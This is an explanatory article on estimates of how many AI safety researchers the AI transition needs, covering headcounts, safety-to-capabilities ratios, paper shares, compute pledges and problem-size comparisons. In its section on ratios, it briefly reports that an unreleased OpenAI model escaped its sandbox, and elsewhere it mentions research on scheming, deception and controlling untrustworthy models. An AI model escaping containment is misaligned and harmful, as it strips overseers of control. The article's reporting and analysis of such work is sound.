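# Forecasts of how many safety researchers the AI transition requires

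## What is being forecast and how many people do the work now

AI safety research is work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. It covers alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), evaluation (testing what a model can do or tends to do), AI security research (protecting models from theft, attack and misuse) and AI governance (the laws, standards and company rules for building and using AI). The field is small, and most of its growth has come since about 2020. Several groups have estimated how many people it needs during the AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to match and then exceed human experts. Their estimates range from a few dozen exceptional researchers to tens of thousands.

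Some of that spread comes from people answering different questions. One is how many safety researchers exist, which can be counted, though the count is messy. Another is how many people organizations would hire, which depends on their budgets, how many newcomers their senior staff can supervise, and who applies. A third is how many people the problem requires, which counting can't answer because it depends on a goal, a date and some model of how research effort turns into safety.

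Demand for new hires is easily confused with the number of researchers needed or already employed. Google DeepMind's safety team wrote in a hiring notice that people were by far its biggest resource bottleneck. This is good evidence that the team would hire more people but weak evidence about how many the world needs, since a well-funded team could report the same shortage in a field that was already large enough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, warns in its analysis of AI companies' job postings that they show which roles a company wants to fill but not how many people already work there.

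A safety researcher works mainly on alignment, evaluation, AI security research or AI governance, while a capabilities researcher works mainly on making AI systems more capable. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person working full time or several part-timers whose hours add up to a full-time job, so two people at 20 hours a week make one FTE. A researcher-year is the work one researcher does in one year. Six hundred researchers supply 1,800 researcher-years in three years, and 1,800 researchers supply the same amount in one. A headcount target without a date therefore doesn't specify how much work will be done.

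### Two counts, three years apart

Stephen McAleese made both of the most detailed public counts. His *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) lists the organizations he could find that worked on reducing existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) and estimates the full-time staff of each. He relied most on web pages that list an organization's researchers, then on asking people who worked there, then on author names scraped from publications, and least on LinkedIn. He used "researcher" to include scientists, engineers and analysts. He estimated that 277 people did technical work and 86 did non-technical work, which included governance, policy and work about the field itself, and rounded these totals to 300 and 100.

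McAleese collected other estimates from the same year that put the technical field at about 100 to 200 people, so his figure was high for its time. His range for the technical total was 99 to 558. This is wider than his entries justify, because he added up all the lower bounds and then all the upper bounds, as if every guess could be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the same entries give a range of roughly 200 to 375. Neither range accounts for organizations missing from the list, which turned out to be the larger problem.

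In September 2025, McAleese repeated the count with longer lists in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* and estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, or 1,100 in all. He first put the technical figure at 620, but a reader noticed that Apart Research was listed twice. The corrected technical total is 604 FTEs at 67 active organizations. That is 120 more than his 2022 model had predicted for 2025 (484), though the difference may reflect the longer lists rather than growth in the field.

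McAleese's exponential fit to the 2025 data gives growth of 21% a year in technical FTEs and 24% a year in technical organizations. The first figure is probably too low. For simplicity, the 2025 model assumes that every organization has had its present staff since it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers from 2010 onward. This inflates the totals for the early years and lowers the growth rate. One reader who remembered 2015 thought at most 30 people were doing such work then, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. The 2022 model assumed that each organization grew steadily from zero, and gave growth of 28% a year.

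Comparing the two totals directly gives growth of 26% to 30% a year, but the lists are not really comparable. Well over 100 of the 604 FTEs belong to groups that the 2022 list lacks even though the 2025 list dates them to 2022 or earlier, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety with 20, so the comparison wrongly counts them as growth. In the other direction, 80 of the 277 people in 2022 were in a row for independent researchers, students and trainees, which the 2025 list doesn't have, and this makes growth look smaller. The roughly 240 FTEs at organizations that began work in 2023 or later do look like solid growth. The largest of these organizations is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50. The data can support an estimate of 20% to 30% a year, but not one much more precise than that.

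No reliable count for 2026 had appeared by late April of that year. If the earlier figure of 604 technical FTEs grows by 21% to 28% a year, it will reach roughly 770 to 820 by December 2026, but this estimate is only as reliable as the starting figure.

The non-technical estimates are less reliable than the technical ones, as McAleese himself judged in 2022. Within days of his first post, a reader went through the organizations one by one and argued that about 55 was a better total than the 93 it then showed. The estimates rise almost sixfold, from 86 in 2022 to about 500 in 2025, which is much faster than the roughly 30% a year that McAleese reports for the non-technical field. Much of the difference must come from a broader definition, since the later list includes advocacy groups. About 80 of the 489 non-technical FTEs in its table are at organizations he classes as advocacy, and the usual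 definitions of a researcher exclude campaigners.

### Who goes uncounted

The main objection to these figures is that they leave out part of the field. One reader, who does technical safety work in academia, pointed out that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organizations. The tables therefore omit anyone who works full-time on safety in an ordinary computer science department without using the label. The same reader suggested Chinese research institutes as an obvious place to look for more researchers. The technical list has one Chinese university group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs.

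McAleese accepted this and described his total as a proxy for the size of the field. His own example of someone it would leave out was a researcher who thinks of herself as working on language models and divides her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. He said he might add a category for such people. He had found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate staff. This method will tend to find groups that advertise themselves as safety groups.

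Another reader estimated how many people the current list misses by comparing two of McAleese's posts. His 2022 post estimated fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, while his 2025 post estimated more than 100 for the same year. The reader reasoned that if each revision finds people who had already been working for years, the current list presumably misses people too, and guessed that the true number was roughly 50% to 100% higher. That would raise the count from 604 to about 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that he had added organizations, and that his new way of modeling staff growth also raises the early years by itself. The second point is right and weakens the inference, since part of the increase doesn't come from newly found people. The list probably does undercount, but 100% looks like the high end.

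The reference page *Safety Research & Resources* relays a much larger estimate from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at the leading companies and in academia. The estimate is second-hand and covers a wider category than the 1,100 figure, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

Other errors inflate the count. The 2025 list includes 25 non-technical FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, whose work includes AI ethics and the humanities. A staff member there guessed that perhaps a quarter of that work bears on the governance of transformative AI. McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each organization's staff worked on safety, and may have guessed too high in some cases. The omissions very likely outweigh the excess for technical work, but it is hard to tell whether they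 do for non-technical work.

### Safety staff at the AI companies

The least believable entries in the 2025 table are those for the big developers. It lists 40 technical safety FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Together that is 90 people, or 15% of the technical total, at companies that train some of the most capable models. When a reader expressed surprise, McAleese explained that he had worked from the companies' published research agendas and outputs, and had counted only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). He conceded that he could be underestimating the numbers at companies that had grown quickly, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

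The low figure for OpenAI has some support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) and that about 16 remained by August 2024. A count of 15 a year later is consistent with that.

McAleese's count is inconsistent with a rough tally of safety staff at the leading companies that the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made in March 2026. Olson's column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), concluded that these staff might all fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, puts the tally at about 373 full-time people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Some 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which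 leaves about 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compared with 70 in McAleese's count.

Counts of OpenAI's safety researchers put the number at 15 in September 2025 and 200 in March 2026. Hiring might explain a little of the difference, but most of it surely comes from different definitions. Mentat notes that the tally does not define "safety role", and that alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its failures), trust-and-safety work and policy are different jobs. A person who removes abusive accounts from a chatbot service does a useful kind of safety work, but almost nobody who asks how many researchers the AI transition requires means to include that person.

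In 2024, a member of Google DeepMind's AGI alignment and frontier safety teams said that any figure from 30 to 50 people was defensible, depending on who was counted, and that this excluded people working on the safety of current products. The teams had grown by 39% the previous year and by another 37% so far in 2024. McAleese's 2025 estimate of 30 is at the bottom of that range, and a reader of his post put the team at 40 or more.

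The boundary has since become harder to draw. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that when their team at Google DeepMind published its last major update, in August 2024, it did much of the company's frontier safety work, which covers severe risks from the most capable models. That work is now spread across a huge number of teams at Google. Some of their alignment researchers now work closely with the people who train Gemini, Google's main model, so that safety methods end up in the product. An engineer who builds a monitoring system into that product may spend six months on safety and the next six on something else. An FTE count could account for this in principle, but it requires time records that outsiders don't have.

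Companies find it easier to name teams than to give headcounts. Five of nine companies returned a questionnaire for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a graded comparison of AI developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Anthropic listed groups for alignment, interpretability, red-teaming and safeguards, among others. Meta listed one team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment and another for AI security. These lists show how each company divides the work but not how many people are on each team.

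| Company | McAleese, 2022 (range) | McAleese, 2025 | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 (5–40) | 40 | none for safety staff alone |
| Google DeepMind | 20 (5–60) | 30 | 30 to 50 by a team member's account in 2024 |
| OpenAI | 20 (5–50) | 15 | about 16 in August 2024, as Kokotajlo told Fortune; about 200 in March 2026 in Olson's tally |
| Meta | not listed | 5 | none |
| xAI | not listed | not listed | 2 or 3 in Olson's tally |

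Palazzolo (2026), who covers Anthropic for The Information, put the company's total staff at around 3,000 in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023. Forty safety researchers would be a little over 1% of the 3,000, although those two figures are eight months apart. That share seems low for a company with at least four separate safety groups.

Replacing McAleese's 85 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the 373 in Olson's tally would raise the technical total from 604 to about 890. That total is too high, because some of the 373 work on policy or on product abuse. Still, changing who counts at three or four companies changes the estimate for the whole field by nearly half. For people who work full time on technical safety in teams set up for that purpose, 600 is a reasonable figure for 2025 and probably a minimum. The number of people whose work makes AI systems safer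 is larger, and nobody has counted it well.

### Why fellows are not yet researchers

Research fellowships train newcomers under an experienced mentor for a limited period. As of spring 2026, they were estimated to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, more than three times the number of technical FTEs in the 2025 count. Governance fellowships add perhaps several hundred more graduates.

Fellows should not be added to the count of researchers, because fellowships are temporary. A three-month fellow supplies a quarter of a researcher-year, so 2,000 of them would supply 500 researcher-years. Most fellows are also junior and need supervision from senior researchers, who are scarce, and mentoring takes time from their own research. This scarcity also makes employers selective. Hiring managers have described looking for people who can contribute with little guidance, which recent fellows usually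 cannot do yet.

Not everyone who trains in AI safety stays in the field. MATS, one of the best-known programs, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. MATS is prestigious, so short or remote programs probably have lower rates.

The figures also don't fit together well. If 80% of 2,000 fellows found lasting work in the field, it would gain 1,600 people a year, but growth of 21% on a base of 604 is about 127. Some fellows go into governance, academic posts or company teams that the count leaves out, and some may complete two programs and be counted twice. Even so, a gap of more than ten to one suggests either that the field is much larger than the lists show or that most fellows don't get safety jobs. Both are probably true to some degree. Many of the programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and several take fewer people than they have room for. So many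 people want to do this work, but there are few posts and supervisors. These hiring figures don't establish how many researchers the problem requires.

### Five ways to set a target

Forecasters approach that question in different ways. Some choose a ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers and calculate the target from the size of the AI industry. Others judge how large and varied the problem is, often by comparing it with big scientific projects of the past, and arrive at thousands or tens of thousands of researchers. A third group believes that a few exceptional people produce most of the progress, so it defines the target by who the researchers are rather than how many there are. Forecasters who expect AI to soon match the best human researchers estimate how many people could still contribute before then. Where laws require evaluations and audits of AI models, forecasters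 can list the tasks and count the staff needed for them.

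## The case for a fixed ratio of safety to capabilities researchers

People who set the target as a ratio usually picture AI development as a race between knowledge of how to make AI systems more capable and knowledge of how to keep them safe. If researchers learn how to build AGI before they learn enough about controlling it, the result could be catastrophic. On this view, the size of the safety field matters little by itself, since 600 researchers might be plenty if capabilities research moved slowly but far too few if it moved fast. They therefore focus on the safety-to-capabilities ratio, the number of safety researchers divided by the number of capabilities researchers.

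A fixed ratio is attractive because it needs no forecast of when AGI will arrive. It also adjusts by itself, since the safety target doubles if companies double their capabilities staff. Supporters have an economic reason to think the ratio will stay too low without intervention. Peter S. Park, a behavioral scientist, compared capabilities research to burning fossil fuels and safety research to developing green energy. Companies and countries gain from being ahead in capabilities while everyone shares the risk, so each has a reason to leave the safety work to others.

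The best-known ratio comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), which compared 300 alignment researchers with "plausibly" 100,000 machine learning researchers working on capabilities, or roughly 1 to 300. Aschenbrenner meant this as a warning that far fewer people were working on alignment than the public discussion suggested. At least one reader found it encouraging, reasoning that humanity had not yet really tried.

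### Carey's model of the race

Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, built a simple mathematical model of the race between safety and capabilities to work out when safety researchers should worry that their findings might also speed up capabilities. In his model, researcher i contributes sᵢ to safety and cᵢ to capabilities, and these contributions add up to the world's totals, s and c. The outcome is good if s > c/k, where the constant k is the number of units of capabilities work that one unit of safety work can offset. If k is 100, the world needs more than one unit of safety work for every 100 units of capabilities work.

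Nobody knows how much capabilities work AGI takes. If it takes c′ units, then in Carey's model a good outcome needs c′/k units of safety work by the time AGI arrives. He assumes log-uniform beliefs about both amounts, which means that every doubling within some range is equally likely. For example, an amount between 1,000 and 2,000 units is as likely as one between 2,000 and 4,000. From this he concludes that the chance of safe AGI rises linearly with s/c.

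That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the world keeps its ratio s/c at a constant value r until AGI arrives. At that point c equals c′, so the world has done rc′ units of safety work. The outcome is good if rc′ > c′/k, which simplifies to r > 1/k. The unknown c′ has dropped out, and everything now depends on beliefs about 1/k, the ratio that a good outcome requires. If those beliefs are log-uniform between a low value a and a high value b, the chance of success for any r in that range is

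P = ln(r/a) / ln(b/a)

P rises with the logarithm of the ratio r, so each doubling of r adds the same amount. If c′ and c′/k are independent and each is log-uniform, P instead follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of r. Carey's linear claim holds only for changes that are small compared with r, or for someone whose beliefs about the required ratio are uniform rather than log-uniform.

The choice between those beliefs makes a large difference. The table below assumes, for illustration, that the required ratio lies between 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 1.

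| Safety's share of all effort | Ratio r | Chance of success, log-uniform beliefs | Chance of success, uniform beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.003 | 16% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 0.031 | 50% | 3% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 80% | 25% |
| 33% | 0.5 | 90% | 50% |

With log-uniform beliefs, doubling safety's share from 3% to 6% helps about as much as raising it from a third to a half, whereas with uniform beliefs the second increase helps about 15 times as much as the first. Someone who starts from log-uniform beliefs, as Carey does, should therefore care most about the early growth of a small field and has little reason to target any one ratio.

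Carey's main practical result still holds after the correction, because it only requires that the chance of success rise with the ratio. A project raises the world's ratio whenever its own ratio, sᵢ/cᵢ, is higher than s/c. Suppose the world devotes 3 units of work to safety and 97 to capabilities, and someone adds a one-unit project split evenly between them. The totals become 3.5 and 97.5, and the ratio rises by 16%, from 0.031 to 0.036, because the extra half unit increases safety work by a sixth but capabilities work by only about half a percent. A project devoted entirely to safety would raise the ratio by a third, so the mixed one does roughly half as much good. In this world, a project does harm only if less than 3% of it is safety work.

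Carey allowed that a few people might contribute to capabilities far out of proportion to the hours they work, for instance by finding an approach outside the current paradigm, by discovering what drives AI progress and so starting a trend, or by launching a very large project. But he thought the typical safety researcher should worry less about helping capabilities and more about how much they contribute to safety.

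One reader objected that if the average participant does a lot of harm, doing slightly less harm than average is not a good deed. This is mistaken within the model, because the project adds to what others do, and adding work with an above-average ratio of safety to capabilities always raises the total ratio. The objection applies only if the outcome depends on something besides the ratio, such as the number of years available.

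Another commenter imagined 10,000 safety researchers against 100 capabilities researchers, and thought the 100 could still kill everyone before the 10,000 had a workable plan. That could mean the required ratio is above 100 to 1. It could also mean that safety work has to happen in a sequence that extra people can't shorten, in which case no ratio would be enough.

A third response is to accept the model but change the threshold. A project's share of safety work should exceed the world's average share over the whole period up to AGI, with most weight on the futures in which the project could change the outcome. If companies and governments later move heavily into safety in those futures, the relevant average might be 30%, and a project that is 10% safety work would do harm. This seems right, and it makes the rule stricter than Carey's example suggests.

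### Why published ratios differ a hundredfold

Carey's 3% was an assumption. Measuring the real figure requires a count of capabilities researchers, and published ratios differ mostly because they use different counts.

The 300 safety researchers in Aschenbrenner's comparison match the rounded technical total in McAleese's 2022 count. The figure of 100,000 capabilities researchers is much less certain. Aschenbrenner supported it by noting that 30,000 people attended ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. Attendance is a loose guide, because many attendees work on things like medical imaging or recommendation systems, which have little to do with AGI, and some work on safety.

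A critic of Park's proposal used an even larger denominator, estimating that there were hundreds of thousands of AI researchers and engineers. Someone replied that a few companies and top universities produce 80% of the progress and that fewer than 1,000 people were pushing general capabilities forward. These estimates are compatible because the first covers everyone in the occupation and the second only those whose work brings AGI closer. The race argument is about the smaller group, but its supporters usually cite the size of the larger one.

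The closest figure to a 2026 count of research staff at frontier developers is the total Olson used, which is more than 11,000 employees at four companies. It includes other staff, such as accountants and recruiters. Salespeople are probably a large part of it, since Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs grew within a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. If sales jobs made up a similar share of current staff, which job postings can't establish, about 7,700 people would be left, and many of those aren't researchers either. The totals are also uncertain because OpenAI and Anthropic report staff numbers only sporadically, as Epoch AI notes in its work on revenue per employee.

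| Safety side | Capabilities side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 300 alignment researchers (2023) | 100,000 machine learning researchers | 1 to 333 |
| 604 technical FTEs (2025) | the same 100,000 | 1 to 166 |
| 373 safety staff at four developers (March 2026) | about 10,600 other employees | 1 to 28 |
| the same 373 | about 7,300 others, if 30% of all staff work in sales | 1 to 20 |
| 300 alignment researchers | 1,000 people pushing general capabilities | 1 to 3 |

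The same 300 people thus give a ratio of 1 to 333 or 1 to 3, depending on the denominator. Changes over time are just as hard to measure. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 604 technical FTEs, which means the ratio doubled in about two years, but only if the number of machine learning researchers stayed constant. The number of papers accepted at ten leading AI conferences rose by 88% between 2023 and 2025. If the number of researchers grew at the same pace, the ratio in 2025 was still about 1 to 300.

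### Safety's share of AI papers

Counting papers avoids having to decide who is a capabilities researcher, because accepted papers form a definite list. People can still disagree about which papers count as safety papers.

The first systematic estimates came from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, published in April 2024, estimated that about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022 were safety-related, or 2% of AI research. Its update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Safety output roughly quadrupled over those years, but its share was still about 2% because the rest of AI research also grew quickly. The share was higher among American authors. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* used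 the earlier data to report that 5% of their 172,621 AI papers from 2017 to 2021 were about safety.

ETO deliberately used a broad definition of safety research. It developed the definition with CSET's analysts, who tested it by labelling articles by hand. ETO then trained a model to apply it to a very large collection of academic literature. The resulting clusters of research included algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning. Few people who worry about losing control of AGI would call all of that safety research.

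*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) uses a much narrower definition of safety in its study of 69,290 main-track papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. It defines safety as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. It classifies general reliability work and AI ethics, such as research on discrimination and privacy, separately. A language model screened every title and abstract, erring on the side of inclusion, and flagged 3,172 possible safety papers. A related model then kept the 2,182 for which safety was a main goal.

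By this measure, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the increase in share came after 2023, rising from 1.5% that year to 4.0% in 2024. For 2020 to 2023 together, Silva's counts give a share of about 0.9%, less than half of ETO's 2%, which is expected because Silva defines safety more narrowly. The two studies also cover different literature, so the comparison is rough.

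The labels look good enough to support the trend. A second model from a different developer matched the first screening on 98% of papers. It matched on 85% for whether safety was a main goal, though much of that agreement could arise by chance. When the two models differed on this, a human reviewer agreed with the study's model in 29 of 34 cases. The larger set of possible safety papers follows the same upward curve, 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher.

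*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a similar method on 55,794 papers from the three largest machine learning conferences. It found that safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come that year. It also searched the full texts for links to safety organizations and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from people outside the dedicated field, whom a list of safety organizations misses. That probably explains much of the gap between safety's 6% to 8% share of papers and a headcount ratio of around 1 to 166.

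The share of papers that are about safety is a poor measure of the work on the gravest risks. In Silva's data, interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of safety papers. Four topics close to the catastrophic scenarios (controlling models that may be untrustworthy, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk) account for 28 papers in six years. That figure is an undercount, because conference counts leave out preprints, company reports and blog posts, where researchers publish a lot of this work. Still, the share of safety papers could double without much more work on these four topics.

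Publications are an even worse guide to the balance inside companies. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles. The share classified as safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that the analysis had missed a separate site where Anthropic publishes many safety posts. More fundamentally, these companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. By this measure, a company that published all its safety work and kept all its capabilities work secret would have a safety share of 100%.

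### A third, a fifth and more than half

The best-known targets were originally set for money and computing power, not headcount. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The closest comparison in Silva's data is the combined share of safety (6.4%) and ethics (6.0%), or about 12% of the papers accepted in 2025. If spending is divided in the same proportions as papers, the share for safety and ethics would have to nearly triple to meet the target. If the target applied to safety alone, safety's share would have to grow fivefold.

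OpenAI's pledge was about compute share, the fraction of a developer's computing power that goes to a given use. In July 2023 the company promised 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, over four years, to a new team working on aligning systems much smarter than people. If the company's computing power grew tenfold during that period, 20% of the original amount would be only 2% of the new total.

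OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and press reports said the team never received the promised share. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that people focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized". The pledge did not protect the team when the company's priorities changed, and outsiders had no figures to check it against.

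Park wanted to go much further, recruiting capabilities researchers into safety until most of the world's AI research was about safety or someone had solved alignment. He proposed persuading researchers one to one, mentoring newcomers so they could train others, and campaigning to make safety work more prestigious than capabilities work. His critic calculated that talking to everyone would take hundreds of thousands to millions of hours from people who could otherwise do safety research. Several prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments without being convinced, and most had good salaries and interesting problems that gave them reasons to stay. Organized persuasion might also put researchers off, or give reckless groups the idea of racing to AGI.

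The critic also made an argument that fits the logarithmic version of Carey's model. If each doubling of effort produces the same gain on either side, nearly all the benefit of moving a person from capabilities to safety comes from adding them to safety. With 300 safety researchers and 100,000 capabilities researchers, one move adds a third of a percent to safety and takes a thousandth of a percent from capabilities. With only 1,000 people on the capabilities side, it takes a tenth of a percent from capabilities, which is enough to matter. Park's plan makes more sense if it targets those 1,000 people. The commenter who put the number below 1,000 thought winning them over would have a high impact, but wanted to practice the arguments on less influential people first.

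The number of safety researchers these targets require depends on how many capabilities researchers there are. A one-third share means one safety researcher for every two capabilities researchers, which is 50,000 people if there are 100,000 capabilities researchers, about 3,700 if there are 7,300, and 500 if there are 1,000. A 20% share would require 25,000, about 1,800, and 250, respectively. The 604 technical FTEs of 2025 therefore meet both targets if there are 1,000 capabilities researchers, but fall short by a factor of 40 to 80 if there are 100,000.

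### Mixed work, relabelling and whether needs grow with staff

A ratio of safety to capabilities researchers assumes that each person works on only one of the two. Park's critic noted that interpretability and learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers, arguably help both. Interpretability and alignment training, which includes most work on learning from human feedback, make up 53% of the safety papers in Silva's data. Carey's model allows for this overlap by giving each researcher an sᵢ and a cᵢ, but nobody has measured those amounts. A headcount counts a person whose safety work mostly makes a product more useful the same as one whose work has no commercial value.

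Mixed work also makes a target easy to meet on paper. A company that has to reach 20% could reclassify its reliability engineers, or the people who remove abusive accounts, as safety staff without hiring anyone. Two recent counts put OpenAI's safety staff at 15 and 200, which gives some idea of how much the total depends on the definition used.

A compute target has the same weakness. In August 2026, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring required about 20% extra compute, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). That happens to match the figure in the 2023 pledge. A loosely worded target could count this monitoring, even though monitoring models is different from researching how to align them. A target that named particular kinds of work and let outsiders inspect the records would be harder to game.

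The ratio can also change without anyone joining the safety field. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Such a pause slows the growth of capabilities knowledge while safety knowledge keeps growing. But Anthropic saw no need to pause, and one company's pause changes the global ratio much less than the company's own.

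The weakest part of the case is the assumption that safety needs grow in proportion to capabilities staff. Some needs plausibly grow with the industry, since a company that releases more models has more to test and monitor. Other work takes a roughly fixed amount of effort. For example, discovering a reliable method for detecting deception in a model would take the same effort whether 1,000 or 100,000 people were building models. Some capabilities staff also add almost nothing to the danger. If a developer hired 1,000 people to improve video generation, a one-third target would require 500 more safety researchers, though the risk of losing control of AGI would hardly have changed.

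The rule can also require too few safety researchers. If AI systems took over half of the capabilities work and a company cut its research staff to match, a fixed ratio would let it halve its safety team while its models improved as fast as before. A ratio of effort, as in Carey's model, would avoid this by counting the work done by machines, but it would still need a value for k. Park's critic thought the world might need twice as much safety research as capabilities research, or only a millionth as much. Neither the one-third target nor the 20% pledge came with an estimate that would narrow that range.

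## The case for thousands or tens of thousands of researchers

Another way to set a target is to estimate how much work the safety problem requires, regardless of the AI industry's size. Kat Woods and Amber Dawn Ace did this in an essay that Ace wrote from Woods's ideas. They thought alignment probably needed tens of thousands of people for several decades. At the time, they counted about 150 people working full time on technical safety, up from about five a decade earlier.

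Woods wrote the essay in response to despair among safety researchers, some of whom had told her that most or all research in their field was useless. She accepted that a chance of catastrophe as high as 95% was defensible, but didn't think the lack of progress so far justified near-certainty. She argued that in most sciences, thousands to tens of thousands of people work for decades for every one who makes a significant breakthrough. The exceptions came early in the Enlightenment, when there were few scientists and many easy discoveries. A young field of 150 people should therefore expect to have little to show. She also gave little weight to the feeling that a solution is far away, since two years before Wilbur Wright helped achieve powered flight, he thought it was fifty years off.

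Woods and Ace gave no source for their rate of breakthroughs, but it can be converted to researcher-years. A field that grows from five to 150 people in ten years supplies roughly 400 researcher-years, while 2,000 scientists working for 20 years supply 40,000. By that standard the field had done about 1% of the work behind one typical breakthrough, so slow progress was unsurprising. But progress would have been just as slow if the problem were impossible to solve, so the slow progress is not evidence that more people would solve it. The number of researchers needed also depends on how many breakthroughs alignment requires, which Woods and Ace did not estimate. Twenty thousand people working for 30 years would supply 600,000 researcher-years, enough for 15 breakthroughs if each takes 40,000 but only two if each takes 300,000.

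Woods also wanted more people because the field had surprisingly few research agendas. More researchers would start more agendas, raising the odds that one was right. If each agenda independently had a 2% chance of success, ten agendas would give an 18% chance that at least one worked, and fifty would give 64%. This argument holds only if newcomers start new agendas, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that growth had brought many new groups but almost no new agendas. Woods imagined 10,000 people spread over hundreds of organizations, but conceded that the field could not yet make good use of that many.

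### Past projects with a few thousand people

Comparisons with particular projects give a lower figure. In the discussion of McAleese's 2025 count, one participant listed rough staff numbers for large scientific projects, which ChatGPT had compiled from web searches. About 3,000 researchers at some 20 centers worked on the Human Genome Project, and about 2,000 worked on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. The ITER fusion experiment has about 2,000 engineers and scientists, and the particle physics laboratory CERN has about 3,000 researchers on site and 15,000 collaborators elsewhere. The participant concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem.

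The list makes thousands of researchers look like a normal size for a big technical effort, but it doesn't show that thousands would be enough for alignment. The genome researchers knew what a finished genome would look like and could measure how much they had sequenced, whereas alignment researchers disagree about what a solution would be. The same participant also gave two extremes, the Apollo program with about 400,000 FTEs and the law of gravitation with one, Newton, and a range that wide includes a precedent for almost any target.

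Someone else replied that having too few researchers would be much worse than having too many. That is a good reason to aim above the best estimate if surplus researchers cost only their salaries and don't hinder the others' work.

### From the steam engine to P versus NP

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a diagram that people often use to compare views on how hard alignment is. Its scale runs from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P versus NP" to "impossible". P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.

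*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) puts researcher-years on this scale using AI models' Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a chain of plausible guesses. The estimates were 15,000 to 30,000 researcher-years for making steam engines safe between about 1700 and 1900, and 3.3 to 3.7 million for Apollo and the rocketry that led up to it, nearly all after 1958. Mathematicians had put an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 into P versus NP, and the author guessed that a solution would take 6,000 to 60,000 in total.

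For AI safety up to early 2026, the models' estimates ran from 3,600 to 27,000 researcher-years, with a midpoint (the geometric mean) of about 10,000. The author couldn't explain why ChatGPT's figures were sometimes more than twice Claude's. If McAleese's count of 604 technical FTEs is the result of steady 21% annual growth, the field had done about 3,500 researcher-years of technical work by the end of 2025, and his non-technical FTEs would add roughly 2,000. The low estimate is therefore too low for the whole field, but 10,000 is plausible if his list misses as many people as its critics think.

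The author's gut feeling is that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% if the more routine work is excluded. If 10,000 researcher-years are 10% to 20% of the work, the total is 50,000 to 100,000 researcher-years. That is a few times more than steam engine safety took and a small fraction of what Apollo took.

Dividing the remaining work by a number of years gives a headcount. The table below assumes that the field has already done 10,000 researcher-years and that staff numbers stay constant.

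| Difficulty | Total researcher-years | People needed to finish in 10 years | People needed to finish in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | 500–2,000 | 170–670 |
| P versus NP | 6,000–60,000 | up to 5,000 | up to 1,700 |
| Alignment, if 10% to 20% done | 50,000–100,000 | 4,000–9,000 | 1,300–3,000 |
| Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | about 330,000–370,000 | about 110,000–120,000 |

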